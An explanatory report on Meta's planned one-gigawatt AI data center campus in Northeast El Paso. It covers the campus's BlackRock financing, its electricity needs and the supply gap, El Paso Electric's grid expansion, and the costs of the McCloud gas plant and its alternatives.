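# Power, water and local impact of Meta's 1 GW AI campus in El Paso

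## The campus, its owners and the utilities that serve it

Meta Platforms is building a data center campus for artificial intelligence in the desert of Northeast El Paso, Texas, near the New Mexico line. The campus will be a group of buildings full of networked computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Meta plans for it to reach one gigawatt and expects the first part to start operating in 2028. Under a venture that Meta and the asset manager BlackRock announced in July 2026, funds that BlackRock manages will own most of the campus, and Meta will rent all of it.

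A campus of this size needs electricity day and night and some water, and El Paso gets most of its water from wells. Residents and officials have argued over who will pay for the gas plant beside the campus, how much water the cooling will use, and whether the city gave away too much to attract the project. When the city council reviewed the project in April 2026, Mayor Renard Johnson called the concerns about water, energy and the environment valid, according to the City of El Paso (2026).

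A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Both are units of power, the rate at which equipment uses or produces electricity, which determines how large the power plants and lines must be. The fuel those plants burn depends on energy, the total electricity produced over time. Energy is usually measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), and one MWh is one megawatt sustained for one hour. A campus that drew exactly 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year would use 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million MWh. The real figure will be lower, since a data center does not draw its maximum power every hour.

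### The site and Wurldwide LLC

The site, between Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue and State Line Road, covers about 1,038 acres (about 1.6 square miles), according to the City of El Paso's *312 Agreement Notice*, a legal notice about the project's tax agreement. The notice lists the investor as Wurldwide LLC, a Meta subsidiary with an address in Wilmington, Delaware. Wurldwide bought the land from the city and holds the city's tax incentives. Its name is also on the utility agreements and state building records, so a search of public records for "Meta" will miss much of the material. Meta's role became public at a council meeting in December 2023, according to Datacenter Dynamics' *Meta behind 1,000-acre data center campus proposal in El Paso, Texas* (2023).

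El Paso is Meta's third data center location in Texas, after Fort Worth and Temple. Brad Davis, a Meta director of data center development, said the company chose El Paso for the site's access to infrastructure and energy, and for a local workforce large enough to build on schedule (Mendoza-Moyers, 2025, *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*).

### The venture with BlackRock

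Meta (2026) set out the terms of the venture on July 28, 2026. BlackRock's funds take 80% and Meta keeps 20%, and each side pays its share of about $14 billion in development costs. At closing, Meta contributes the land and unfinished construction, together worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta then receives about $1 billion back, which leaves it with about $1.3 billion in the venture against BlackRock's $4.9 billion, close to the 20% it owns. Meta also manages the construction and, later, the property.

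BlackRock borrowed heavily for its share. A BlackRock holding company, Sopaipilla Investor, sold $12.5 billion of bonds, according to Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026). Meta says the bonds finance part of BlackRock's investment. *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead treats the $12.5 billion as the balance left after both partners' contributions, but those sums total far more than $14 billion. Meta's description fits better, although the bonds exceed BlackRock's 80% share of the $14 billion, which is $11.2 billion. Interest during construction and the cost of the bond sale may account for the difference, but Meta did not explain it in the announcement.

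Meta's initial lease runs for four years, which is short for a project of this kind, and four extension options could bring the total to 20 years. The bonds mature in November 2048, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026), so investors are lending for about two decades to a project that Meta has committed to lease for four years.

A residual value guarantee covers part of that risk. Under certain conditions in the first 16 years of the lease, Meta must make up any shortfall between the property's value and a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and declines over time. If the threshold had fallen to $9 billion and the campus was worth only $5 billion, Meta would owe up to $4 billion. Meta did not list the conditions in its announcement, but the obvious one is a decision to leave.

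The structure appeals to Meta largely for accounting reasons. Stanciuc explains that the company can book its use of the campus as rent instead of adding to the $125 billion to $145 billion of capital spending it already expects for the year. The risk for El Paso is that Meta can end the lease after four years. The guarantee would then compensate the owners of the buildings but not the electric utility's other customers, who would need separate protection if the equipment built for Meta lost its main user.

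### From $800 million to $14 billion

The city and county estimated the investment at $800 million when they first backed the project in December 2023. That figure appears in both the City of El Paso's *Meta Takes Major Steps Toward Building Hyperscale Data Center in El Paso* (2023) and the legal notice. Datacenter Dynamics reported that week that the sum was for a first phase, and that there could be up to five phases of about 800,000 square feet each.

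Meta broke ground in October 2025 and raised the investment to more than $1.5 billion, an increase Davis attributed to the industry's rush into AI. Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) tied the $1.5 billion to an initial phase with about 100 permanent jobs and said the site could grow to 1 GW. When Meta updated the post on March 26, 2026, it planned to invest more than $10 billion, create more than 300 permanent jobs and expand the site to 1 GW. The venture's $14 billion followed four months later.

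The last figure is more than 17 times the first, but much of the rise is because the first two figures covered one phase and the last two covered the whole campus. If "first phase" meant roughly the same thing in 2023 and 2025, its cost nearly doubled.

It is unclear whether the project's expected cost rose from $10 billion to $14 billion. Meta's July announcement put total development costs at about $14 billion and also described an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta". The $10 billion cannot be Meta's 20% share of the total, which would be $2.8 billion. It may be the March estimate, made when Meta planned to own the whole campus. It may also include spending outside the venture, such as computers. Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026) gives both figures without reconciling them, and Meta has published too little about the $10 billion to show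 that the difference is a cost overrun.

The $14 billion pays for buildings and for long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) points out that Meta did not mention chips, which can cost far more than the rest. Meta has put the cost of its larger Louisiana campus at more than $50 billion, while Bloomberg, cited by SiliconANGLE, puts it at $250 billion with chips and related items included. The same five-to-one ratio would bring the El Paso total to nearly $70 billion, but this is a rough estimate based on a single comparison.

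### Building plans and construction

On April 15, 2026, Wurldwide registered its building plans with the state under the name Project Seafox. The entry in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists 12 new buildings and five substations, which step high-voltage power down for the buildings. Work was scheduled to run from November 2025 to the end of February 2029. Because the start date is earlier than the filing, some of the 12 buildings were probably already under construction.

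The entry also gives an area of 25.9 million square feet, which is the size of the land. It equals 596 acres, and Wurldwide described the site work as covering about 600 acres. The project profile in Cleanview's *Meta El Paso (McCloud)* mistakenly presents the figure as the size of the buildings.

It is also unclear what the registered cost of $289 million covers. Hardin (2026), in *Meta tees up $10 billion data center campus near El Paso*, treats it as the price of the first of five phases. Spread over 12 buildings, it would be about $24 million each, which is hard to reconcile with a $14 billion campus. The registration is for a disability access review, and its cost figure may leave out most of the electrical and cooling equipment. A permit for another address on the same avenue offers a hint, since it appeared to cover early groundwork and support buildings, not the halls that hold the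 computers, according to Hoodline's *Meta's Mega Data Hub Muscles Onto Stan Roberts Avenue* (2026). However, Hoodline is a weak source, and the permit and the registration may differ in scope.

Cleanview gives the most specific account of progress, based on satellite images from May 6, 2026. Crews had laid foundations for three data center buildings, begun to raise two of them, and started the roof of one. No generating equipment was visible. By late July, Meta counted more than 2,300 workers on the site. Meta had brought land and unfinished work worth $2.3 billion to the venture, about a sixth of the development budget, so Stanciuc's description of the campus as "half-built" in July overstated its progress.

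Cleanview lists the full gigawatt for 2028, but Meta says only that the venture expects to begin bringing capacity online that year. The 12 buildings have a registered completion date in 2029, so a gradual start looks more likely than a full gigawatt in 2028. The gigawatt is also a round number, since Proximo's report on the planned bond sale put the campus at 960 MW.

### The utilities and the commission

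El Paso Electric is the regulated utility serving El Paso and part of southern New Mexico. It has about 460,000 customers, according to EnergyCapital's *Texas data center proposed by U.S. Army*, and an investment fund with ties to J.P. Morgan bought it in 2020. James Schichtl, one of its vice presidents, told the state that the campus at full operation would be the utility's largest retail customer. The utility has reason to welcome Meta, because a data center that runs constantly brings steady revenue, as Mendoza-Moyers notes, and El Paso Electric earns a profit margin on the infrastructure it builds to serve one. That infrastructure will include McCloud, a 366 MW natural gas plant next to the campus.

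El Paso Water is the public utility that supplies the city's water and treats its wastewater. It delivers around 40 billion gallons a year, mostly from groundwater wells but also from the Rio Grande. In 2023 it agreed to supply the campus.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas ("the commission") decides whether a regulated utility such as El Paso Electric may build a power plant and what it may charge, including how much of Meta's costs it can pass on to other customers. On December 3, 2026, the commission approved the McCloud plant on the condition that Meta pay all associated costs (Walton, 2026, *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*). The plant is to be islanded at first, meaning not connected to the wider grid, though El Paso Electric could connect it later.

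### Timeline

- December 4, 2023: The city and county announce their support for a Meta data center with an estimated investment of $800 million.
- October 15, 2025: Meta announces the groundbreaking and an initial phase of more than $1.5 billion.
- December 2025: El Paso Electric asks the commission for permission to build the McCloud plant.
- March 26, 2026: Meta raises its investment to more than $10 billion and commits to 1 GW.
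- April 15, 2026: Wurldwide registers plans for 12 buildings and five substations.
- May 5, 2026: Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reveals that Meta is preparing a financing package of roughly $13 billion.
- June 2026: The city council votes down a proposal for negotiations that could have ended Meta's tax incentives, as Gallegos (2026), in *Meta says it will keep supporting projects in El Paso*, reports.
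- July 28, 2026: Meta and BlackRock announce their venture.
- September 2026: State administrative law judges recommend approval of the McCloud plant if El Paso Electric assures that other customers will not pay for it, according to Pskowski (2026), in *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas*.
- December 3, 2026: The commission approves the plant.
- 2027: El Paso Electric plans to start the plant.
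- 2028: Meta and BlackRock expect the first computing capacity to come online.
- February 28, 2029: Wurldwide's registered completion date for the 12 buildings.

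## How much power the campus needs and where it will come from

El Paso Electric expects the campus to need more than 440 MW in 2027 and possibly 1 GW in 2029. The utility's existing plants are to supply 220 MW and the McCloud plant can produce 366 MW, which leaves 414 MW of the 1 GW without a clearly assigned source. El Paso Electric is negotiating for gas plants that could cover the gap and plans new power lines to the area. But many of these projects are due only in 2029 or 2030, and the utility's other customers need new capacity too.

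### The load, year by year

The expected load has risen along with the investment. When El Paso Electric applied for a special rate for Wurldwide in August 2024, it described a data center with a peak demand of over 100 MW, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposed Order*. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) reports that Wurldwide originally asked for 220 MW and that the commission approved rates based on that load. Because 220 MW is also "over 100 MW", both figures may describe the same plan.

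Meta then sped up construction. El Paso Electric calls the original 220 MW Region 1 and the accelerated second stage Region 2 (Perez, 2026, *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant to power Meta*). In its filings for the McCloud plant, the utility projected demand of more than 440 MW by 2027 and "potentially" 1 GW by 2029.

Gary Demasi, a Meta vice president, said at a business summit in March 2026 that the campus would reach the full gigawatt in 2028, according to Cleanview. El Paso Electric's date of 2029 is the better guide, because the utility has to time its lines and power plants to the load. The 2029 date also fits the registered completion date of the buildings.

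The 440 MW figure for 2027 is also hard to take literally, because Meta plans to start operating the campus in 2028. Testing equipment before then takes power, but probably not 440 MW for long. The figure may be the capacity Meta wants available in 2027, with actual use reaching it later.

The campus will use most of its peak power around the clock. In the rate case, El Paso Electric expected the original data center to have an annual load factor, or average demand divided by peak demand, above 90%. At a 90% load factor, a 220 MW customer draws 198 MW on average, and a 1 GW campus would use about 7.9 million MWh a year (1,000 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). The larger AI campus could have a different load factor.

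### Power at the meter and power at the computers

A data center campus's 1 GW capacity can mean the power that reaches the computers or the total power the campus draws from the utility. The total is higher because it includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power divided by the power that reaches the computers.

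Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, a plausible value for a modern data center, a campus drawing 1 GW at the meter would have about 909 MW for its computers, and running 1 GW of computers would take 1,100 MW. PUE rises on hot afternoons, when cooling equipment works hardest and the rest of El Paso is running its air conditioners. At 1.2, 1 GW of computers would need 1,200 MW.

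El Paso Electric's 1 GW figure is a demand forecast, so it should mean power at the meter. Meta's target is less clear. If Meta means 1 GW for the computers alone, the campus would need roughly 100 MW more than the utility has forecast, and the supply gap would grow from 414 MW to about 514 MW.

### El Paso Electric's peak, plants and reserves

El Paso Electric's customers set a demand record of about 2,173 MW in July 2020, according to El Paso Electric (2020). The campus's first 220 MW would add about 10% to that record, and the full gigawatt would add about 46%. The record has probably risen since then, because peak demand grew by more than 100 MW in several of the past five years, according to El Paso Electric's *System Expansion Plan 2027-2036* (2026).

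The expansion plan also lists the utility's local power plants. Those in service total 1,671 MW of gas, 817 MW of solar and 340 MW of batteries, excluding a 45 MW gas unit that the utility classifies as retired. El Paso Electric's planners assume another 747 MW of imports into the El Paso area. Gas and imports total 2,418 MW, only 245 MW above the 2020 record.

That is a rough measure of spare capacity. It leaves out solar, which still produces power at the 4 to 5 p.m. peak, and batteries, which can supply power for a few hours. It also leaves out growth in demand since 2020. El Paso Electric plans to retire 74 MW of gas capacity at the end of 2027 and another 376 MW by the end of 2031, so some of its new plants will only replace old ones.

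A utility must keep some of its capacity as operating reserve to cover sudden failures, such as a generator that trips. After El Paso Electric joined a reserve-sharing group, it had to hold back capacity equal to about 7% of its hourly obligations, or 90 to 115 MW in the busiest months, according to its *Response to Vinton Steel LLC's First Requests for Information*. At that rate, a gigawatt of load on the grid would require another 70 MW of reserve.

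El Paso Electric also has to meet a planning reserve margin, which is capacity above the forecast peak that a utility arranges years ahead in case plants fail or demand grows faster than expected. With a 15% margin, for example, serving the campus's 1 GW load would take 1.15 GW of dependable capacity.

### A Texas city on the Western grid

El Paso is on the Western Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the western United States. Most of Texas is on a separate grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). El Paso Electric can trade power with utilities in New Mexico and Arizona, but it cannot draw directly on wind and solar farms on the ERCOT grid. El Paso Electric follows the requirements of the Western Electricity Coordinating Council in its reliability planning.

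In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused approval of grid interconnections for data centers during an audit, according to the Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). It is unclear whether the pause affected El Paso.

El Paso Electric can draw on the larger grid only as far as transmission lines can carry the power. The utility assumes in its plan that it can import 645 MW through southern New Mexico, based on its contractual rights, and 747 MW into the El Paso area. These figures measure flows across different boundaries, so they should not be added. Even if El Paso Electric sent all 747 MW to the campus, it would fall short of 1 GW.

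To raise these limits, the utility plans a group of 345-kilovolt (kV) lines and substations on the western side of its system, with most of the work due in May 2028. Higher-voltage lines can carry more power, and 345 kV is the highest voltage in the plan. Each of the main new western lines could carry more than 2,000 MW, although the amount El Paso can import also depends on the rest of the network.

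Another connection, a direct-current tie near Artesia, New Mexico, is less useful for the campus. Such ties carry power between grids that are not synchronized. In April 2026 El Paso Electric asked New Mexico regulators for permission to build a 200 MW replacement (*Application for a Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity*, 2026). The expansion plan schedules the replacement for 2031 and assumes no power will flow over the tie until then.

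### Accounting for the gigawatt

El Paso Electric's existing plants are to supply the first 220 MW. Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso* reports that the utility had earlier said existing infrastructure would support the data center. But according to Mendoza-Moyers, the utility also told the commission it assumed the data center would require two large solar farms. "Existing" may therefore mean that no new plant is dedicated to the first 220 MW, even though the system as a whole needs more capacity.

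Cleanview reports that Kelly Tomblin, El Paso Electric's chief executive, said "Meta will fund the next 220 through new energy infrastructure." She was almost certainly referring to the McCloud plant, not a further 220 MW of supply. The two 220 MW blocks add up to the 440 MW load that the utility projected for 2027, and it told the commission that McCloud would serve Region 2.

The 366 MW McCloud plant would serve a load of 220 MW at first, leaving 146 MW to spare. An islanded plant needs some spare capacity because it cannot draw power from the grid when generators fail or need maintenance.

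This makes the gap harder to measure. Adding up the capacity gives the usual result:

- 220 MW from existing plants + 366 MW from McCloud = 586 MW
- 1,000 MW − 586 MW = 414 MW without an assigned source

If McCloud's spare generators must stay in reserve, the plan covers only about 440 MW of load, and the gap is closer to 560 MW. A grid connection would let other plants back up McCloud, which could free more of its capacity for the campus. El Paso Electric would still need reserves somewhere on its system.

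The likeliest candidates for the rest are in El Paso Electric's *Application to Amend Its Certificate of Convenience and Necessity*, which the utility filed in April 2026 for two solar and battery projects. In July 2025, it had asked developers for 500 MW of new resources by the summer of 2027, and more in later years. It received 101 proposals and chose nine:

| Resources | Capacity | Due | Status in April 2026 |
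|---|---|---|---|
| Felina battery | 150 MW | 2027 | Seeking state approval |
| Copperhead and Black Mountain | 300 MW solar, 250 MW batteries | 2028 | Seeking state approval |
| Four smaller projects | 75 MW solar, 245 MW batteries | 2028 | In negotiation |
| Gas resource | 450 MW | 2029 | In negotiation |
| Gas resource | 162 MW | 2030 | In negotiation |

The two gas resources total 612 MW, nominally enough to close either version of the gap. But El Paso Electric sought the bids to serve its Texas customers generally, eight months before Meta committed to a 1 GW campus, and did not choose the two resources specifically for Meta. Any capacity that goes to the campus is unavailable for the growth that prompted the request for bids.

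The timing is tight even without the full campus. Only the 150 MW Felina battery is due in 2027, the year the utility said it needed 500 MW. Other projects and short-term purchases could make up part of the difference.

Batteries are also poorly suited to such steady demand because they only store power. Copperhead's 200 MW battery can deliver about 800 MWh, or about four hours at full output. A 1 GW campus with a 90% load factor would use that much in about 53 minutes. Solar farms can recharge the batteries by day, but supplying the campus overnight would take far more storage or another source.

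In May 2026, El Paso Electric sought another 100 to 400 MW for its New Mexico customers, for delivery between 2027 and 2032 (El Paso Electric, 2026). El Paso Electric's *Powering Responsible and Innovative Growth in Southern New Mexico* (2026) also presents special rates for new customers of more than 10 MW and more than 30 MW, so other large users may compete for the same equipment and lines. Project Jupiter, a much larger data center project nearby, will have its own power supply.

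Meta (2026) told the city council in a June 2026 letter that it would pay for the new generation its campus needs. It also said it was selecting clean energy projects with El Paso Electric under a special tariff. Meta did not name the projects or say how much of the remaining load they would cover at night.

### The substations and lines

Besides enough generation, the campus needs a network that can deliver the power. Meta is responsible for the equipment on its own side. The state registration lists five substations, while Cleanview counts six that the customer will own. El Paso Electric will build the larger substations and lines that connect the area to its system, and Meta says its payments will cover hundreds of millions of dollars of new energy infrastructure.

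El Paso Electric does not name Meta in its descriptions of these projects. But several carry the McCloud name, and the utility attributes them to "large load growth" in Northeast El Paso:

- **McCloud East**, a 115 kV substation, has a listed date of January 2026. The work that routes an upgraded 115 kV line through it has a date of January 2027.
- **McCloud Central and McCloud West**, two 345 kV substations, are due in January 2028. Each will cut into an existing 345 kV line, so that power can flow to the area from two directions on that line.
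- **A voltage stabilizer** at McCloud Central is due in May 2028. It will hold the voltage steady as demand and power flows change.
- **A 345 kV line from McCloud Central to Pine**, a new substation in far east El Paso, is due in May 2029.
- **A 345 kV line from McCloud West to Vado**, a new substation on the western side of the system, is due in May 2030.

The area needs several routes because a basic grid planning rule requires the system to stay within its emergency limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or transformer. If one line carried most of the campus's power and failed, the flow would shift to the remaining lines within moments and could overload them. Extra lines to McCloud Central and McCloud West spread that flow.

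These are the planners' target dates for putting the equipment in service. El Paso Electric warns in the plan that scheduling problems may delay projects and force it to use temporary measures.

It is also unclear how fully the plan accounts for the campus. The planners added 100 MW of load a year for the first five years, then smaller amounts, for a ten-year total of 690 MW, which is less than the campus alone could add by 2029. They may have modeled part of Meta's load separately, since the plan includes substations for large loads in the area. But the plan's list of power plants omits the McCloud plant and draws mainly on a resource study from September 2025, before Meta committed to 1 GW.

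### If the load arrives before the supply

The plan depends on the load, the power plants and the lines arriving in roughly the right order:

| Year | Expected campus load | Main supply and grid works due |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 440 MW | 220 MW from existing plants; the 366 MW McCloud plant |
| 2028 | Between 440 MW and 1 GW | McCloud Central and West substations; western 345 kV lines |
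| 2029 | Potentially 1 GW | McCloud Central–Pine line; 450 MW of gas, if negotiations succeed |
| 2030 | Up to 1 GW | McCloud West–Vado line; 162 MW of gas, if negotiations succeed |

The City of El Paso objected that Wurldwide's load will reach the electric system before the McCloud plant is running (*City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN*, 2026). It was concerned that existing customers could face costs and risks in the meantime.

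The danger depends on which part of the load arrives before the McCloud plant is ready. El Paso Electric has always planned to serve the first 220 MW from its own system, with or without McCloud, so that load will use up spare capacity whether or not the plant is late. If McCloud is the only source for the second 220 MW, a delay would leave Meta with buildings it cannot power, but other customers would keep their supply.

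Other customers' supply would be at risk if El Paso Electric agreed to serve some of the second block from the grid while Meta waited for the plant. On a hot afternoon, the utility would then have to import more power, up to the limit of its lines, or draw on its reserves. If several plants failed at once, it might have to reduce supply to some customers. A firm rule limiting the campus to 220 MW from the grid until new capacity is ready would prevent this.

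McCloud's schedule leaves little room for delay. The commission approved the plant in December 2026, so El Paso Electric has at most about 13 months to get it running by the end of 2027. Once it runs, the plant provides some protection against late transmission lines, because a five-year bridge period that began in 2027 could last until 2032, two years after the McCloud West–Vado line is due.

That protection covers only about the first 440 MW. Beyond that, the campus needs both more generation and stronger connections, and a delay in either could slow its expansion. If the buildings are ready in early 2029, Meta could have to wait for the Pine line in May, the 450 MW gas resource later that year, or both. Meta could add computers more slowly or pay for more on-site generation, which would take time and need its own approvals.

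The campus could also use less power than planned. The city pointed out that the need for McCloud after 2029 depends on future growth at the data center. If Meta stops well below 1 GW, El Paso Electric could have more plants and lines than it needs, though other customers on its system might eventually need them as demand grows.

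## The gas plant built for the campus and the alternatives to it

The McCloud plant will burn natural gas in 813 small engines. El Paso Electric proposed it because Meta wanted power sooner than large turbines could provide it. At the latest estimate, the plant will cost about $1,508 per kilowatt of capacity, 58% more than a large turbine the utility started up in 2023, and its electricity will also cost more. El Paso Electric gave reasons for rejecting some alternatives but, according to the city, sought no bids and made no long-term cost comparison. Meta plans to match the campus's electricity use with renewable energy, but that will not reduce the gas McCloud burns while the plant is disconnected from the wider grid.

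### How 813 small engines power an island

The plant's 813 engines each drive a generator that produces up to 450 kW, for a total of up to 366 MW. They will stand on 31 acres next to the campus, Perez reports. Enchanted Rock, the Houston company that will build and operate the plant, links its generators into strings of 1.5 to 3.5 MW, according to MetaTrader's *Dear Future ERock Stock Fans, Mark Your Calendars for June 10*. The generators run without water, an advantage in a desert city (Transformers Magazine's *$500 M gas-powered plant for $10 B data centre*).

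During the bridge period, McCloud will have to match Meta's demand by itself, second by second. If it falls short, the electrical frequency will drop and equipment will start disconnecting to prevent damage.

Small engines make this easier. If one engine fails, the plant loses 0.45 MW, about 0.2% of a 220 MW load, and the engines already running can cover it. El Paso Electric's Newman 6 turbine produces 228 MW, so a power system isolated from the grid that relied on one turbine of that size would lose all power whenever the turbine failed.

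Serving 220 MW takes 489 engines at full output, which leaves 324 spare. If each engine is available 90% of the time and failures are unrelated, about 732 engines would be ready on average, and the number would almost never fall below 700, or 315 MW. McCloud could then reliably serve about 300 MW, more than the 220 MW in Meta's second block of load. That would leave the campus about 480 MW short (1,000 − 220 − 300), between the earlier estimates of 414 and 560 MW.

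The plant's weak point is what its engines have in common: a broken gas line could stop all of them, and a software fault or design defect could stop many at once. The City of El Paso argues in *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN, Cites Deficient Analysis* (2026) that the utility did not adequately evaluate reliability or the record of comparable projects.

The city also says that the gas turbines in El Paso Electric's own resource plan use less fuel and last longer than McCloud's engines, but its announcement gives no figures. The difference in fuel use depends on the type of turbine. A combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, typically needs about 6.4 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, while a large turbine on its own needs about 9.9 million. Gas engines of around 20 MW can need as little as about 8.3 million,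 but engines as small as McCloud's generally need more. McCloud is therefore likely to burn far more gas per MWh than a combined-cycle plant, but perhaps no more than some turbines running on their own.

If the second block has the 90% load factor that the utility expected of the first, it will draw 198 MW on average, or 1.73 million MWh a year. With gas at $3 per million Btu, burning an extra million Btu for each MWh would add about $5 million to the annual fuel bill.

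Working life is harder to compare. A New Mexico hearing examiner put the projected life of the Newman 6 turbine at 40 years or more, according to Vote Solar's *Hearing Examiner Recommends Denying Proposed El Paso Electric Gas Plant Expansion*. An engine's life depends heavily on how many hours it runs. An average load of 198 MW would require 440 of McCloud's engines at full output. If the operator rotated all the engines evenly, each would run about 4,700 hours a year, while a backup generator may run for less than a hundred. After five years, each engine would have run for nearly 24,000 hours, so McCloud's engines could be well worn by the time they join the grid.

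Meta says the McCloud plant will connect to the grid once the grid has adequate infrastructure. El Paso Electric would then have less reason to run it constantly, since a utility normally uses its cheapest plants first. McCloud would probably run mostly at peak times and during emergencies. Engines that start quickly suit that role, but the plant's fixed costs would be spread over far fewer megawatt-hours.

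### Enchanted Rock and the schedule

Enchanted Rock, which now calls itself ERock, sells generators to customers worried about outages or waiting for a grid connection. It had installed about 1,000 MW at more than 400 sites by the time it filed to go public in 2026, according to EnergyCapital. That averages about 2.5 MW per site. McCloud will be nearly 150 times that average, and Cleanview calls it the biggest facility the company has built.

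The city called the technology unproven. That seems too strong for the engines themselves, given how many the company has installed, but it is a fairer description of hundreds of them running around the clock as the only supply for a 220 MW load.

ERock, the manufacturer of McCloud's equipment, also has other customers to supply. It agreed in 2026 to provide 470 MW of equipment to the AI company Anthropic, and expects to turn most of its $1.7 billion order backlog into revenue by the end of 2027, the year McCloud is due. A second Houston factory should raise ERock's assembly capacity to 1.2 GW by the end of 2026. If that is an annual rate, the company could build both the Anthropic and McCloud orders within a year, provided the factory reaches full production on time.

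ERock's finances matter too, because El Paso Electric will rely on the company to run the plant once it is built. ERock lost $59 million in 2025 on revenue of $183 million. McCloud's original price of $473 million is about 2.6 times that revenue. ERock has since raised $400 million in a stock offering, which makes a near-term cash shortage less likely.

El Paso Electric planned to start construction in 2026 and finish in 2027 (Boulard (2026), in *El Paso Electric Announces Plans for 366 Megawatt Electric Plant*). ERock reported the start of construction with its second-quarter results, months before the commission approved the plant. It may have meant site preparation or factory work, since satellite images showed no generating equipment in May.

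To install all 813 generators between the approval and the end of 2027, crews would have to average about two a day. But a modular plant can start running before it is complete. Under the 90% availability assumption, about 575 engines would serve a 220 MW load with a reasonable number of spares, so a delay to the last few hundred need not hold up the campus.

### The alternatives

El Paso Electric told the commission that it had explored ways of adding power quickly and that the gas engines were the fastest. The city responded that the utility had evaluated no alternatives and had chosen the project at Wurldwide's direction. Both accounts could be true if "explored" meant that the utility ruled out options because of time or land constraints, without asking suppliers for prices. Utility spokesperson Jacob Reyes told Inside Climate News that the customer had requested gas as the fastest option.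 Pskowski reported in September, when the administrative law judges made their recommendation, that the utility had considered only gas.

| Option | El Paso Electric's objection | What the utility studied |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Up to three years to procure | Included in its resource plan, but no bids for Meta's second block |
| Solar beside the campus | Thousands of acres needed, not available | No bids or long-term cost comparison |
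| Solar with batteries beside the campus | The same lack of land | No bids or long-term cost comparison |
| Solar and batteries elsewhere, by power line | None reported | Bids in 2025 for its Texas customers generally |

The utility's estimate that large turbines would take up to three years is plausible. Its July 2025 request for bids produced two large gas resources, due in 2029 and 2030. But three years from the December 2025 application would be the end of 2028, only about a year after McCloud's deadline. Meta does not expect to begin operating the campus until 2028, so the case for small engines depends on the value of having the plant about a year sooner.

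That year is worth a lot to the campus's owners. At an interest rate of 6%, for example, the $12.5 billion of bonds sold for the project would cost $750 million a year, whether or not the buildings had power. McCloud costs about $200 million more than the same capacity would at Newman 6's price. A turbine plant would have delayed only part of the campus, but Meta could still reasonably prefer to pay more to avoid that delay.

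Officials had led the public to expect solar power for the campus. El Paso Electric's chief executive, Kelly Tomblin, said in 2024 that Meta required solar or other renewable power, and a utility representative told the commission in 2025 that the data center would likely use solar. Under the city's 2023 agreement, however, the company "shall not be obligated to pursue" alternative energy sources. By January 2026, Tomblin was arguing that a data center needs power around the clock and that it would be hard to supply this with renewables and storage alone.

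The land objection is valid for a solar farm large enough to replace McCloud. A desert solar farm might average 30% of its maximum output over a year and need about seven acres per megawatt of capacity. Producing an average of 198 MW would then take 660 MW of panels on about 4,600 acres, more than four times the area of Meta's site.

A smaller solar farm might fit on the site. Wurldwide's registered site work covers about 600 of the 1,038 acres, and the remaining 440 or so could hold about 63 MW of panels if Meta had no other use for the land. The panels would average about 19 MW, a tenth of the second block's needs. The engines would still have to cover the full load at night, so the panels would save fuel without replacing many generators.

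El Paso Electric conceded that solar with batteries beside the campus could "theoretically" supply the data center, but raised the same problem of land. Running a 198 MW load on batteries through 14 hours without useful sun would take about 2,800 MWh of storage, three and a half times the amount planned for the utility's Copperhead project. Several cloudy days in a row would require more storage or a backup plant.

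A solar farm could be built elsewhere and connected by power line, despite the lack of land next to the campus. El Paso Electric was already pursuing such projects. Its *Public Notice* shows that it sought approval for 100 MW of solar with a 100 MW battery in December 2024, a year before it applied to build McCloud. The Copperhead project will connect to an existing line in El Paso, and the Black Mountain project will send power from a site near Afton, New Mexico.

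The stronger objection to remote solar is timing. Copperhead and Black Mountain are due in the second quarter of 2028, almost three years after El Paso Electric requested bids. The first 345 kV substations to bring more grid power to the campus are also due in 2028. Remote solar would probably have missed a 2027 deadline, and other plants would still have had to supply power at night. But it could have supplied part of the load from 2028, perhaps with a smaller gas plant beside the campus. There is no sign that the utility priced this combination.

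A utility normally compares bids because its customers will pay for whatever it chooses. The comparison matters less when a single customer pays for everything and wants speed. It still matters at McCloud because El Paso Electric intends to ask to add the plant to its general system after the bridge period, and other customers could then have to pay for a choice that Meta made for its own reasons.

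### The cost of building the plant

El Paso Electric originally estimated that the 366 MW plant would cost $473 million, or about $1,292 per kilowatt. In June 2026, the city gave the cost as $551.8 million, or about $1,508 per kilowatt, an increase of $78.8 million (17%). Newman 6 cost $217 million for 228 MW, or about $952 per kilowatt.

Neither the city nor the utility has publicly explained the cost increase. The plant's capacity stayed at 366 MW, so added capacity does not explain it. El Paso Electric had to amend its filing after Meta expanded the campus to 1 GW, according to Argus Media, and may have updated the cost then. Alternatively, $473 million may be the price of ERock's work, and the higher figure may also include the utility's own expenses, such as financing during construction. EnergyCapital was still using the lower figure after the city published the higher one, which fits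 the second explanation but does not prove it.

The estimate could rise again. Newman 6 had a larger cost increase, if it is the gas unit that Energy-Storage.news' *El Paso Electric elects for 100MW of storage in 370MW capacity push* priced at $143 million. Vote Solar later put the cost at $160 million, and the final figure was 52% above the first.

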